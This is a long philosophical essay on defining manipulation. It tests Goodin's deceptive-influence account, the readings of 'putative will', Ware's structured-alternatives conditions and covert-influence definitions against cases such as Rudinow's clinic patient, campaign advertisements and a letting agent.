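# Defining manipulation as deceptive or covert influence: Goodin, Ware, Susser and the cases that resist them

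## What must a definition of manipulation explain?

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. People use the word for a wide range of conduct. A candidate makes a misleading claim about a rival's record. A child nags a parent for an ice cream. One spouse makes the other feel guilty to get their own way, and a group of adolescents pressures a member who will not conform. A governing party redraws the electoral districts so that its opponents win fewer seats. The philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) gives a longer list in *Manipulation in Politics* and allows that some items may turn out, on reflection, not to be manipulation.

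According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the first recorded English use of "manipulation" to mean the psychological control of other people dates from 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Two older definitions define manipulation by something the target does not see. The political theorist Robert Goodin wrote in 1980 that manipulation is deceptive influence against the target's "putative will", which is roughly what the target would have chosen otherwise. Alan Ware in 1981, and later Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum in 2019, defined it as covert influence, meaning influence that the target is unaware of or does not understand. To judge either definition, we first need to know which neighbouring things it has to exclude.

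### Influence, persuasion, coercion and deception

"Influence" is the neutral word for anything one party does that changes what another believes, feels, chooses or does. Political scientists often speak of power instead. Under Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Noggle points out that this definition covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. It therefore doesn't distinguish among them.

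Rational persuasion influences someone by offering reasons they can weigh. Coercion influences someone by leaving them only one acceptable option, usually through a threat. Patrick Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) contrasts the two with two men who want Valerie's money. Cody tells her "your money or your life". Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody is trying to coerce her and Rick is trying to persuade her, but neither is trying to manipulate her. Neither man needs to deceive her either, which would mean intentionally causing her to believe something false.

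The nagging child does not fit any of these descriptions. The child gives the parent no new reason to buy an ice cream and tells no lie, and the parent can still refuse. The misleading campaign claim looks like a reason, but the candidate knows that it is a bad one. It is therefore natural to place manipulation somewhere between persuasion, coercion and deception. The philosopher Allen Wood distinguishes it from coercion. In the wording of Harrison's (2015) review of the essay collection *Manipulation*, a coerced person acts because no acceptable alternative remains, whereas manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys other philosophers who use a scale of pressure, with persuasion at zero, coercion at the maximum and manipulation in the middle. Others treat manipulation as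 a form of trickery and model it on deception.

Taken literally as a definition, "somewhere in between" covers too much. In Todd's example, someone who wears cologne on a date hopes to influence the other person without giving reasons or making threats, but few people would call that manipulation. The amount of pressure also cannot be what separates manipulation from coercion. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and then a rich eccentric who teases the same man with a real offer of a million dollars for them. The man may well find the money harder to resist than the threat, yet the threat is coercive and the offer is at most manipulative.

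Deception also fails as a simple criterion. Suppose someone needs a favour from a colleague who cannot resist flattery. He praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he really admires. Cohen counts this as manipulation although the flatterer says nothing false. One could object that the colleague probably forms a false belief about why he praises her so often. But this objection relies on what the flatterer conceals, not on what he says, and that is different from deception about the facts. We can call it covert intent, meaning that the influencer conceals an aim, even if the influence itself is in plain view.

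### Smith at the clinic

Joel Rudinow described a still harder case in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation. Smith tells the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic that he has had another terrible battle with his wife, and that if the clinic does not admit him he will end up drunk, brawling, and finally in the emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses, saying that the clinic's facilities are already overburdened and that admitting Smith would be a misuse of them. Smith answers that in that case he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with a police escort. The policemen report that they have "talked him down" from the tower and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight for observation, and the clinic admits him.

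Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the policemen and the officer. If so, he manipulated them in different ways. The policemen act on the false belief that Smith is a suicide risk. The officer believes nothing false, since Smith announced the whole plan at the desk before carrying it out. Smith instead changes the officer's situation, so that a refusal that was reasonable at the start of the hour is no longer a viable choice once the police are standing there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case with a psychiatrist in place of the officer. The hospital's rules oblige her to admit a patient at a police officer's request, and Smith gets past her by "gaming the system".

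Noggle calls what Smith does to the policemen psychological manipulation, which is getting one's way by changing the target's state of mind. He calls what Smith does to the officer situational manipulation, which is getting one's way by changing options, rules or procedures. The officer's case is also close to coercion. If coercion means leaving someone with one acceptable option, Smith seems to have coerced the officer, and he even gave warning of it. Perhaps the difference is that Smith never threatens the officer with harm and instead uses other people's duties to rule out refusal. But under this definition of coercion, it doesn't matter how the options are removed, so anyone who wants to classify the officer's case as manipulation needs to explain why it should.

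Some tactics of situational manipulation change people's decisions, while others change only the outcome. Legislators who oppose a bill may attach a "wrecking amendment" to it, a clause so unappealing that the bill's own supporters change their votes and reject it. Given the new text, they are right to do so. Smith's treatment of the officer works in the same way. By contrast, a party that gerrymanders draws electoral districts so that it wins more seats than its votes would otherwise bring, without anyone having to vote differently. In 1986, the political scientist William Riker described all such manoeuvres as "structuring the world so you can win".

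This is awkward for definitions that begin "manipulation is influence that...", because they exclude gerrymandering from the start. A new district map need not change what any voter believes, feels, chooses or does, so it does not influence voters in the ordinary sense. According to Noggle, psychological and situational manipulation may be one phenomenon, two related ones, or two unrelated ones that share a name. A theorist may therefore accept the exclusion. Claudia Mills, for instance, prefers to reserve the label for tactics that alter something inside the chooser. Cohen objects that this restriction goes against common usage and is hard to maintain, since there is no sharp line between working on a person and working on that person's surroundings.

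Cohen seems to be right at least about the shading. In one example, a man named Irving will end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he wishes. Strictly speaking, he has changed her options, because she can no longer do what she prefers and keep the friend. By the test of what the manipulator alters, his emotional blackmail therefore counts as situational. Iago, in *Othello*, also changes the situation when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Yet as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Irving's blackmail tampers with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief tampers with Othello's. The clinic case shows a real difference between the policemen and the officer, but nobody has yet stated it in a way that sorts every other case correctly.

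### Definitions and counterexamples

Most philosophers who write about manipulation look for necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if every instance of manipulation meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if everything that meets them all is manipulation. Philosophers then test a proposed definition on real or invented cases, which Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the method of cases. A definition fails if it excludes some instances of manipulation (too narrow) or includes things that aren't manipulation (too broad).

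A short exchange between Rudinow and Todd illustrates how this goes. Start with the following proposal:

1. If A influences B's behaviour by deceiving B, then A manipulates B.

Rudinow's counterexample is a man who stands at a fork in the road and knowingly sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. In Todd's version he earns a dollar for every car that arrives in Minsk. The man deceives the travellers and they drive where he wants, but it seems wrong to say that he manipulates them. Rudinow's explanation was that the man takes advantage of a goal the travellers already had, namely getting to Pinsk, and does not try to change it. That suggests a repair:

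2. If A deceives B into changing B's goals, then A manipulates B.

In Todd's next version of the story, the man tells the travellers that a horrible accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that they had better go to Minsk instead. This time he has changed their goal by deceiving them, but if they found out, they would probably say he had duped them, not manipulated them. Todd suggests that the trick lacks a certain sophistication, since it relies only on the general human tendency to believe what people say and not on any special knowledge of the travellers. He leaves it to a future account to say what sort of sophistication manipulation requires.

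A defender of the second proposal could reply that the man at the fork does manipulate the travellers. A counterexample always leaves this choice between revising the definition and rejecting the intuition, and rejecting the intuition is sometimes reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a well-supported theory might lead people to revise their verdicts on some familiar tactics. It also notes that some verdicts depend on details. For example, making Tonya feel guilty about what she is planning may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral. But a theorist who overrules ordinary judgement often enough is no longer describing what people mean by manipulation and has given the word a technical meaning. That may be sensible in political science, but it is a different project, and the theorist should say so.

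Besides covering the right cases, a definition of manipulation should explain why people use one word for all of them. Rudinow's final definition said, in effect, that to attempt manipulation is to attempt to influence someone either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. An "either... or" definition like this can cover many cases, including the guilt trip and the campaign lie, without explaining why both are called manipulation.

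It is unclear how much trust these intuitions deserve. Jongepier and Klenk worry that "our" verdicts may be those of philosophers from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that people in other places or periods might judge differently. Surveys could widen the sample, but they would settle little if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. Manipulation may also have no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Its instances may instead be related by family resemblance, each like the central cases in some respects, with no single feature common to all. Cohen argues for a view of this type and concludes that a stray counterexample does not refute a definition, since social concepts are bound to be somewhat vague. This seems fair for the man at the fork, where opinions can reasonably differ. It is a much weaker defense when the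 counterexample is a central case, because on a family-resemblance view other instances count as manipulation only by resembling the central cases.

### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

Calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism, which makes it tempting to build the criticism into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question of which forms of influence are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is immoral. A moralized definition answers both by making wrongness part of what manipulation is, as one might define murder as wrongful homicide. A neutral definition answers only the identification question.

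Wood uses the murder example and argues for the neutral approach. He thinks moral argument should point to "objective facts about a situation" that justify approval or disapproval, not just express it, and that words like "coercion" and "manipulation" are more useful if they pick out such facts. Suppose someone asks what is wrong with a social media platform and is told that it is manipulative. If "manipulative" already means "wrongfully influencing", then, as Jongepier and Klenk explain, much of the answer amounts to saying that the platform is wrong because it is wrong. In an earlier paper, *Exploitation* (1995), Wood likewise denied that exploitation is unjust by definition and tried to explain why people regard it as typically wrong.

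Manipulation also sometimes seems perfectly all right. Wood gives the example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security drag the heckler out, and many people would applaud him. Those who link manipulation with wrongness can make a weaker claim. Todd finds it plausible that manipulation is prima facie wrong, meaning that it always needs an excuse or a justification, and the politician may have one. Marcia Baron lets moral reactions guide the theory more than Wood would. She holds that an adequate account has to explain the common disapproval of manipulation.

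A neutral definition can account for that fact without including a moral verdict. It can define manipulation by a feature that people have independent reasons to dislike, such as deception, and leave open whether those reasons are decisive in a given case. Goodin's definition and the covert-influence definitions are both of this type, since one can establish that a belief is false, or that an influence went unnoticed, without first making a moral judgement.

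The choice also affects which counterexamples count. On a neutral definition, the politician's trick can be manipulation even if he was justified, and the cologne can be manipulation even if it is harmless. Theorists do not always keep to this. Cohen follows Wood in seeking a purely descriptive concept, but part of his reason for denying that dressing up for a job interview is normally manipulative is that it is the reasonable and responsible thing to do. That is a reason to think dressing up is innocent, but it does not settle whether it is manipulation.

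## How does Goodin's test work, and what is a putative will?

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), a book about political power, Robert Goodin defines manipulation as one way of exercising that power. In the wording that Noggle quotes, a manipulator exercises power "deceptively" and "against the putative will of its objects". The "objects" are the targets, and their putative will, on the usual reading, is what they would have chosen without the manipulation. Goodin turned the two conditions into a test with two questions, whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the putative will of the people it affects. It counts as manipulation only if both answers are yes.

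Goodin's test works especially well on a dirty trick from election campaigns, in which callers falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, includes this trick among the cases a theory should cover. Suppose one of these voters had planned to vote after work but stays at home because of the call. The caller has given her a false belief, so the answer to the first question is yes. She would have voted without the call, so the answer to the second is also yes, and the caller has manipulated her. If the polling place really had closed, the call would have been useful, and the first answer would be no. If she had believed the caller but gone to check anyway, and voted, the second answer would be no, and the caller would have tried but failed to manipulate her.

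Other cases are harder to classify because both key terms are unclear. "Putative will" can be read in at least three ways, and Goodin applies "deceptive" to tactics that need not give anyone a false belief.

### Power that its targets cannot see

Goodin made deception a condition because he thought manipulation has to escape its target's notice. In the strongest sense, he wrote, it "actually happens invisibly", a remark Noggle also quotes. Goodin cited the way people talk as support. People who say "I was manipulated" or "they are manipulating you" take themselves to be revealing something the target did not know at the time. This describes many conversations, but people also say "stop manipulating me", usually to someone whose methods they understand very well.

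Political scientists have trouble detecting invisible power because their usual ways of finding out who holds power in a community depend on what people can see. Robert Wechsler, a specialist in local government ethics, explains Goodin's argument in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*. Residents asked who runs the town cannot report power they don't know about, studies of actual decisions miss whatever happened out of sight, and researchers cannot fully count each person's resources because nobody knows the extent of the secret ones. Goodin also thought that manipulators rely on unwritten rules that one group shares and the other does not understand.

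The second condition reflects the idea that power has to overcome something. Manipulation, in another phrase that Noggle quotes, "involves bending another's will". According to Wechsler, Goodin required that the target suffer some abuse, not just that the manipulator benefit. Wechsler would drop this condition and define manipulation as power exercised deceptively. He argues that people cannot resist what they do not know about, so when officials act in secret there may be no opposing will to bend. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the usual reading of "putative will" requires only that people would have objected had they known. Residents who have never heard of a corrupt contract may have no view about it, but many of them would have opposed it if the officials had not kept it quiet.

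### Goodin's catalogue of tactics

Much of the book describes tactics, and Goodin thought only a few of his cases were ethically worrying. The first group of tactics concerns information. Politicians lie, and the common belief that they all do gives the individual liar some protection. They keep secrets, which is safer than lying because nobody can catch them in a falsehood, although it exposes them to blackmail and leaves other officials without information they need. They also spread propaganda, which Goodin called "the flip side of secrecy": it publishes favourable facts instead of withholding embarrassing ones, and what it publishes is accurate "as far as it goes". Finally, they can release so much information that people no longer know what to think.

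Other tactics work through language. Politicians can choose terms that make an issue hard to think about clearly, which Goodin called laying linguistic traps. Rhetorical tricks hide the weak part of an argument. In one of Goodin's examples, a judge or bureaucrat who claims to be "merely following the rules" asks listeners to assume premises that he does not and could not argue for. "Rigging the obvious" makes a biased arrangement look natural. Wechsler illustrates this with his own town, which lets local contractors bid ten per cent more than outsiders and still win. Officials present the policy as good for the town, but Wechsler thinks it mostly benefits the contractors, who are also among the main campaign contributors. Symbolic rewards, the last item, buy off citizens who had demanded something more substantial. Wechsler's example is the ethics programme that a government sets up after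 a scandal and then leaves with little power or money.

If deception means intentionally causing a false belief, only some of this is deceptive. Secrecy may leave people ignorant without misleading them, and propaganda consists of true statements. Goodin must therefore have had something wider in mind. Wechsler quotes another of Goodin's formulations, which describes manipulation as influence "accomplished by distorting or withholding information".

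Goodin limited his book to tricks that get around people's reason and set aside tactics that play on their psychological weaknesses. Wechsler doubts that this distinction is valid, because playing on a weakness is a very common way of getting around someone's reason.

On the book's penultimate page, Goodin warns that "the really troublesome forms of manipulation tend to be impersonal and self-perpetuating". He advises readers to look first at who regularly wins in a political system and then to investigate why. The advice is sensible but hard to combine with his test, because a political system can keep people misinformed without anyone intending it, and then it's unclear who is deceiving them.

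### Three readings of "putative will"

In ordinary English "putative" means supposed or assumed. Wechsler does not see how anyone could assume what the will of the public is. Whether this is a serious problem depends on what exactly one has to suppose, and there are at least three possibilities:

1. *The but-for reading.* The target's putative will is what she would have chosen if the influencer had not intervened.
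2. *The informed reading.* It is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them properly.
3. *The influencer's reading.* It is what the influencer takes her will to be.

Noggle attributes the first reading to Goodin. On this reading, an influence is contrary to the target's putative will exactly when the choice she makes under that influence (C1) differs from the choice she would have made without it (C0).

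Many honest influences meet this condition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, describe the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, so working late would earn the team more commission. She can also offer overtime pay, threaten to fire anyone who refuses, or make the same threat when she has no authority to fire anyone. Suppose the team would have gone home at five but in each case stays until eight. C1 then differs from C0 every time, so the second question has the same answer for the argument, the incentive, the coercive threat and the bluff. Only the bluff counts as manipulation, because the other three involve no deception.

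Under Goodin's test, whether an influence counts as manipulation depends almost entirely on whether it is deceptive. Noggle observes that rational persuasion can also lead people to act in ways they were not initially inclined to. It differs from manipulation in that it does so by bringing their choices into line with the facts, or their preferences into line with their deeper values. The will clause excludes only deceptions that do not change the person's choice, such as a guest's false claim to have enjoyed the dinner.

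The clause also settles the dispute about Rudinow's man at the fork in the road. He leaves the travellers' goal unchanged, but his lie leads them to take a road they would not otherwise have taken. On the but-for reading, both answers are yes, so the man is a manipulator by Goodin's test.

The informed reading would make the will clause matter more to the test. It resembles a definition by the political theorist James Fishkin, which Noggle places in a different family of theories. For Fishkin, a message is manipulative if its sender means to change someone's views in a way that she would not accept if she thought it over under good conditions. On the informed reading, the manager's argument about summer customers does not go against the team's will if it is a good argument, because well-informed salespeople would accept it.

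However, the informed reading has trouble with manipulation that is for the target's own good. In another of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's examples, a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight plans an evening of drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends plot to share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles, unaware of the plot, and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues conclude that her friends have manipulated her. On the informed reading, the friends have done nothing contrary to her will, since she already agreed that it would be better not to drink. The same would be true if they had invented every figure in the articles. But lying to a friend to get her to do the sensible thing is a familiar kind of manipulation, and a definition should include it even when the liar is right about what is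 sensible.

Gregory Whitfield proposed the third reading as part of a definition meant to replace Goodin's, which he thinks conflicts with considered judgements. On Whitfield's account, as Noggle quotes it, the manipulator (A) tries to make the target (B) will or do something "other than what A takes B's will, preference or intention to be". This shifts the standard from the target's will to the manipulator's view of it. Whitfield also adds a condition about concealed intentions. Noggle's own early theory makes a similar choice, judging the target's beliefs, desires and emotions by the ideals that the manipulator has in mind for them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* supports this choice by comparing manipulation to deception, which depends on what the deceiver takes to be true.

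This fits the fraudulent caller, who clearly means to keep people away from the polls, whatever any particular voter was going to do. It fits organisations less well. Noggle points out, against other theories that rely on the manipulator's beliefs, that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement. They may disagree about what the voters want, and the person reading the script over the phone may have no opinion about the next voter on the list.

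### When the target would have chosen the same anyway

Suppose one of the voters on that list means to vote but stays at home because of the false call. An hour later a violent storm begins, which would have kept him at home anyway. C0 and C1 are the same, so on the but-for reading the caller has not manipulated him.

Lawyers know this difficulty from but-for tests of causation, which fail when two fires reach a house and either alone would have destroyed it. The same problem arises in the election case if two callers tell a voter the same lie and either call alone would have been enough. Neither caller changed what he would have done, because the other call would have had the same effect, so the test would wrongly clear them both.

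Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum drop the will clause. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that manipulation interferes with the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. They support this with a passage from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture, pick his own pictures and write his own lectures, even though a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. If people care about making their own choices, and not only about what they end up with, then secretly steering a choice deprives them of something they value even when the result is the same.

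A defender of Goodin could answer that the caller tried to manipulate the voter and failed, and that the attempt was bad enough. But in an important sense the attempt succeeded, because the voter stayed at home because of the lie. A better reply is to count an influence as contrary to the target's putative will if it changes either what he chooses or why he chooses it. This handles both the storm and the two callers, provided that we ask what the voter would have done without either call. However, nearly every deception that affects a decision would then meet the condition, so Susser and colleagues lose very little by leaving it out.

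A target who has not made up his mind raises a different problem, because "bending another's will" suggests that there is already a will to bend. The but-for reading does not strictly need one, since it depends on what the target would have chosen in the end, and often there is a fact about that. Perhaps he would have compared the candidates over the weekend and voted for the incumbent. But if he would have decided on a whim in the polling booth, there may be no fact about what he would have chosen, and then the second question has no answer. The influencer's reading is also hard to apply, because a campaigner who thinks a voter is undecided does not think he has a preference to overturn. The informed reading does better, since what someone would want with full information may be clear even before he has thought about the matter. It would be strange if lying to undecided voters were harder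 to classify as manipulation than lying to committed ones, especially as campaigns have more reason to do it.

Finally, a person can have conflicting wills. Suppose the woman who loves martinis resolved in January to stop drinking. By March her resolve is failing, and she is about to order one when a friend tells her, falsely, that her sister has been boasting about her success in giving up alcohol. She feels proud and orders water. Without the lie she would have had the martini, so on the but-for reading the friend acted contrary to her will. But the lie also helped her keep her resolution. On the informed reading, her will would probably be the resolution, and on the influencer's reading, it is whichever of the two the friend regarded as her real will.

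The friend seems to have manipulated her, if only in a kindly way, and the but-for reading counts this as manipulation. Now suppose that she would have resisted the martini anyway, after a struggle. The friend tells the same lie for the same reason, and it makes her feel the same pride, yet the but-for reading no longer counts it as manipulation. It is hard to believe that the classification depends on how a struggle that never took place would have ended.

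### How wide is "deceptive"?

If the will clause contributes so little, Goodin's definition depends on what counts as deception, and theorists disagree about that. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), Shlomo Cohen retells the case of a pharmaceutical company that makes its tranquilliser pills blue because people associate blue with tranquillity. Buyers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are more potent than a rival's orange ones. By the usual definition this is deception, since the company intentionally causes a false belief. Cohen regards it as manipulation without deception, because the colour of a pill does not express a proposition and so cannot be true or false.

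Others use the word more broadly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, contrasts a narrow sense, which requires false beliefs, with a broad sense that covers leading people astray about one's aims or methods, even if they form no belief about either. The difference matters for a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and they soon had him lecturing from the hallway. The students told him nothing false, and he need not have had any belief about why he was moving, so they deceived him, if at all, only in the broad sense.

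Two American campaign advertisements are standard test cases. In the 1964 presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's side ran the Daisy advertisement against Barry Goldwater. A little girl counts petals as she plucks them from a flower, and then a nuclear bomb explodes. KGOU's *Oklahoma Engaged* (2020) describes the advertisement as warning of a possible nuclear war if Goldwater won. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear, although people often treat Daisy as a paradigm of political manipulation.

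Goodin's defenders could point out that the advertisement, by Noggle's own description, not only frightens people but also insinuates that Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. If Johnson's campaign wanted viewers to believe this but thought it was untrue, the campaign deceived them even in the narrow sense. But this defence makes the verdict depend on what the campaign's members privately thought of Goldwater. If they really were afraid of him, the advertisement was honest and therefore not manipulative.

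Goodin could defend his verdict by calling the Daisy advertisement deceptive because it made viewers more afraid than the evidence warranted, but he would then be adopting a rival definition. This wider sense of "deceptive" would give the expected verdict on Daisy whatever its makers believed. It would also exclude emotional appeals that Noggle does not consider manipulative, such as Churchill's wartime speeches and public campaigns about the dangers of smoking, as long as the emotion fits the facts. But whether an emotion fits the facts is a different question from whether someone has deceived the audience. It is central to Noggle's own theory, in which a manipulator tries to move the target's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be.

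Goodin could instead say that Daisy's case falls outside the subject of his book because she plays on a psychological weakness. This reply is consistent, but it would mean that he defined only one kind of manipulation and left out an example many people would mention first.

The other advertisement comes from the 1988 election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. It concerned Willie Horton, a Black man imprisoned for murder in Massachusetts, who committed further violent crimes on furlough while Dukakis was governor. In *The Spot*, Diamond and Bates (1992) examine how campaign advertisements of the period used subtext to appeal to voters' racial attitudes and fears.

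Here a wider sense of "deceptive" helps Goodin more. The crimes were real, but one horrifying case is weak evidence of how well a furlough programme works in general. This is close to what he meant by propaganda, where each statement is accurate as far as it goes but the selection misleads. The extension is modest, since a misleading selection can leave viewers with a false belief about Dukakis's record. The main difficulty is that every short advertisement has to select, so the test needs a way to tell a misleading selection from an ordinary one. The wider sense also doesn't cover the racial subtext, because an advertisement can stir up a prejudice that viewers already have without giving them any new belief, true or false. The will clause further excludes viewers who had already decided to vote for Bush and did so for the same reasons as before, since they did not act against their putative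 will.

Social proof is the tactic of exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd. Noggle regards its use in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple as clear examples of manipulation, but sees nothing deceptive in it. Some versions do seem deceptive, however. A politician who hires people to cheer is deceiving the onlookers. A genuine crowd can also mislead onlookers who take thousands of cheering people for thousands of independent judgements, when most are cheering because the others are. An organiser who counts on that mistake comes close to deception in the narrow sense. But social proof also works on people who make no mistake about the crowd and do not want to stand out. To count these cases as manipulation, Goodin would need the broad sense of deception, on which the organiser misleads people about his aims or methods.

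The broad sense could extend as far as a tax campaign in Minnesota. The state told citizens that ninety per cent of Minnesotans pay their taxes, to encourage the other ten per cent to comply. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the information, because the figure was true but its purpose may have been hidden. Yet most people can guess why a government would tell them this. If an unstated purpose were enough for deception, many public messages would be deceptive. Susser and colleagues avoid this result for graphic warnings on cigarette packets by arguing that the average person easily works out why they are there, and the same could be true of the tax figure.

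Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that some manipulation makes use of the victim's reasoning instead of interfering with it. Wartime propaganda may work this way. Suppose an army drops leaflets on a besieged garrison, saying truthfully that a relief column has turned back and that earlier prisoners have received food and medical care. The soldiers draw the sensible conclusion and surrender, as the besiegers intended. It is doubtful that these leaflets are manipulative, since they look like rational persuasion by an enemy. They become more suspicious if the besiegers knew that a second relief column was a day away and chose not to mention it. The leaflets would then be deceptive in Goodin's wide sense, which includes withholding information.

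But withholding information is not always deception. Cohen, who lists Goodin among those who hold that all manipulation is deceptive, distinguishes between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark. He cites James Mahon, who holds that preventing someone from acquiring a true belief keeps them in ignorance but does not deceive them. He also cites Thomas Carson, who makes an exception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide the information. Carson's exception would cover much of Goodin's list of examples, because officials often owe the public the facts they conceal. It would not cover the besiegers, who have no such obligation to the garrison. We would also sometimes have to decide what an official owed the public before we could say whether the official deceived anyone, and Goodin's definition would lose some of the neutrality that made it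 attractive.

Krstić and Saville extend the concept differently, arguing that deceiving someone who is uncertain need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning. For instance, a general might fake preparations for a landing at one port, knowing that the enemy will suspect a trick but cannot safely ignore the preparations. The enemy divides its forces without ever believing that the landing will take place there. Krstić and Saville conclude that deception under uncertainty must consist of covert manipulation. However plausible this conclusion is, Goodin cannot use it, because he defines manipulation in terms of deception and his definition would become circular.

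The remaining, broad sense of deception requires only misleading people about one's aims or methods. Susser and colleagues understand Goodin roughly this way. They treat his "deceptive influence" as another name for hidden influence, and use the term "hidden influence" themselves to distinguish it from causing false beliefs. This may well be the best interpretation of Goodin, who thought that manipulation happens invisibly, but it does not cover everything that people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use to change Tonya's mind. Exaggerating the advantages of a choice is plainly deceptive, and making her doubt her own judgement often is. But Irving can nag, sulk or threaten to end the friendship while Tonya knows exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

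## How does Ware's account of structured alternatives work?

In *The Concept of Manipulation*, Alan Ware (1981) set out to explain what manipulation is, how it relates to power and why it matters to democratic theory. He submitted the article before he knew about Goodin's book, and after Goodin lent him a typescript, he decided not to rewrite the article to show where they agreed. Ware's definition has four conditions, compared with the two questions in Goodin's test, and only the third condition concerns what the target does not see.

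### The four conditions

Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, quote the conditions in full. If A is the influencer and B the target, A manipulates B when all of the following are true:

1. B's tastes, way of life, values or choices, his reasons for those choices, or how firmly he sticks to them, differ from what they would have been without A's intervention.
2. A restricts B's alternatives, or structures them so that B becomes more likely to choose some of them or less likely to choose others.
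3. B does not know about, or does not understand, the ways in which A affects his choices.
4. People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position morally responsible for all the results of structuring B's alternatives.

The first condition excludes attempts that make no difference to B. It is deliberately wide and, as Burnell and Reeve point out, covers persuasion too. It is wider than Goodin's will clause because a change in B's reasons is enough. It therefore holds for the voter whom a storm would have kept at home anyway, since the false call about his polling place changed his reason for staying. It does not resolve the case of the two callers who tell a voter the same lie, unless hearing it twice made him surer of it.

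The second condition requires A to bring the change about by acting on B's alternatives. Someone may come to love jazz from hearing a neighbour's records through the wall, but the neighbour does not meet this condition because he has done nothing to that person's alternatives. B need not make the choice A wanted, since making a choice more likely does not guarantee it. Burnell and Reeve infer that for Ware, unsuccessful manipulation means deflecting B in a direction that A did not intend or did not most prefer.

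Ware's third condition excludes open influence. An employer who offers overtime pay makes one alternative more attractive to her staff, but they understand how the offer affects them. Ware contrasts his approach with an older tradition, associated with the political scientist David Easton, that identifies manipulation by concealed intent. On Ware's account, A's aim may be obvious, provided that B does not see how A is pursuing it.

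The fourth condition has exceptions. A is not responsible if A is not a moral agent, if B is negligent, or if B can still choose at least one alternative that imposes no costs on anyone. A is also not responsible for structuring he did not intend or did not know about, or for results that a reasonable person in his role could not have foreseen. So a new shop assistant who accidentally puts the coffee on the wrong shelf does not manipulate customers, even if he changes what dozens of them buy without their noticing.

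This last condition makes Ware's definition less neutral than one based on covert influence alone, because applying it requires a moral judgement about the influencer's responsibility. The definition is still not fully moralized, because people can be responsible for good results as well as bad ones.

### Restricting and structuring

Restricting alternatives is easier to understand than structuring them. Smith restricted the admitting officer's alternatives by returning to the clinic with a police escort. Noggle suggests that Ware included both restricting and structuring so that his definition would cover situational as well as psychological manipulation. If so, the third condition partly defeats that purpose. The officer knew what Smith was doing because he had told her, so on Ware's definition he manipulated only the policemen.

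Ware's example of structuring is A's withholding information from B. Because withholding information about an option doesn't change the option itself, Noggle concludes that structuring acts on the psychological process by which B chooses. This seems right for the example, but Ware's condition refers to structuring the alternatives, and some arrangements affect both the alternatives and the process. In a note, Ware describes the American "long ballot", which made a great many minor offices elective. Its Progressive critics complained that voters knew nothing about the candidates for these offices and voted for one party throughout, which gave party bosses patronage. The long ballot made this way of voting more likely by giving voters more choices than they could sensibly make, without taking any away.

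Ordinary cases also blur the difference between restricting and structuring alternatives. Suppose a letting agent wants a client to rent a flat by the canal rather than one on the hill. He could let the hill flat to someone else, which would restrict her alternatives. He could show her both flats without mentioning that the rent on the hill includes heating, which would structure them. Or he could never tell her about the hill flat. It would still be available, but she could not set out to rent it because she would not know it existed. Burnell and Reeve think Ware conflates two levels here, the range of alternatives that B takes to be open and the attention B pays to one of them.

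This matters more for how much counts as structuring than for which half of the condition applies, since either half is enough. If A structures B's alternatives whenever he makes some choice more likely, then almost anyone who deliberately changes another person's choices does so, and the second condition adds very little to the first. If structuring means controlling what B knows about the alternatives, the condition excludes much more.

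### The letting agent

Suppose the agent, Martin, earns a bonus on the canal flat and keeps quiet about the heating. His client, Leila, compares the two rents and takes the canal flat, although she would have taken the hill flat had she known about the heating. Her choice is different because of Martin, so the first condition holds. He structured her alternatives by withholding a relevant fact. She doesn't realise he has left anything out, and people would normally hold a letting agent responsible for doing this on purpose. If none of the exceptions applies, Martin has manipulated her.

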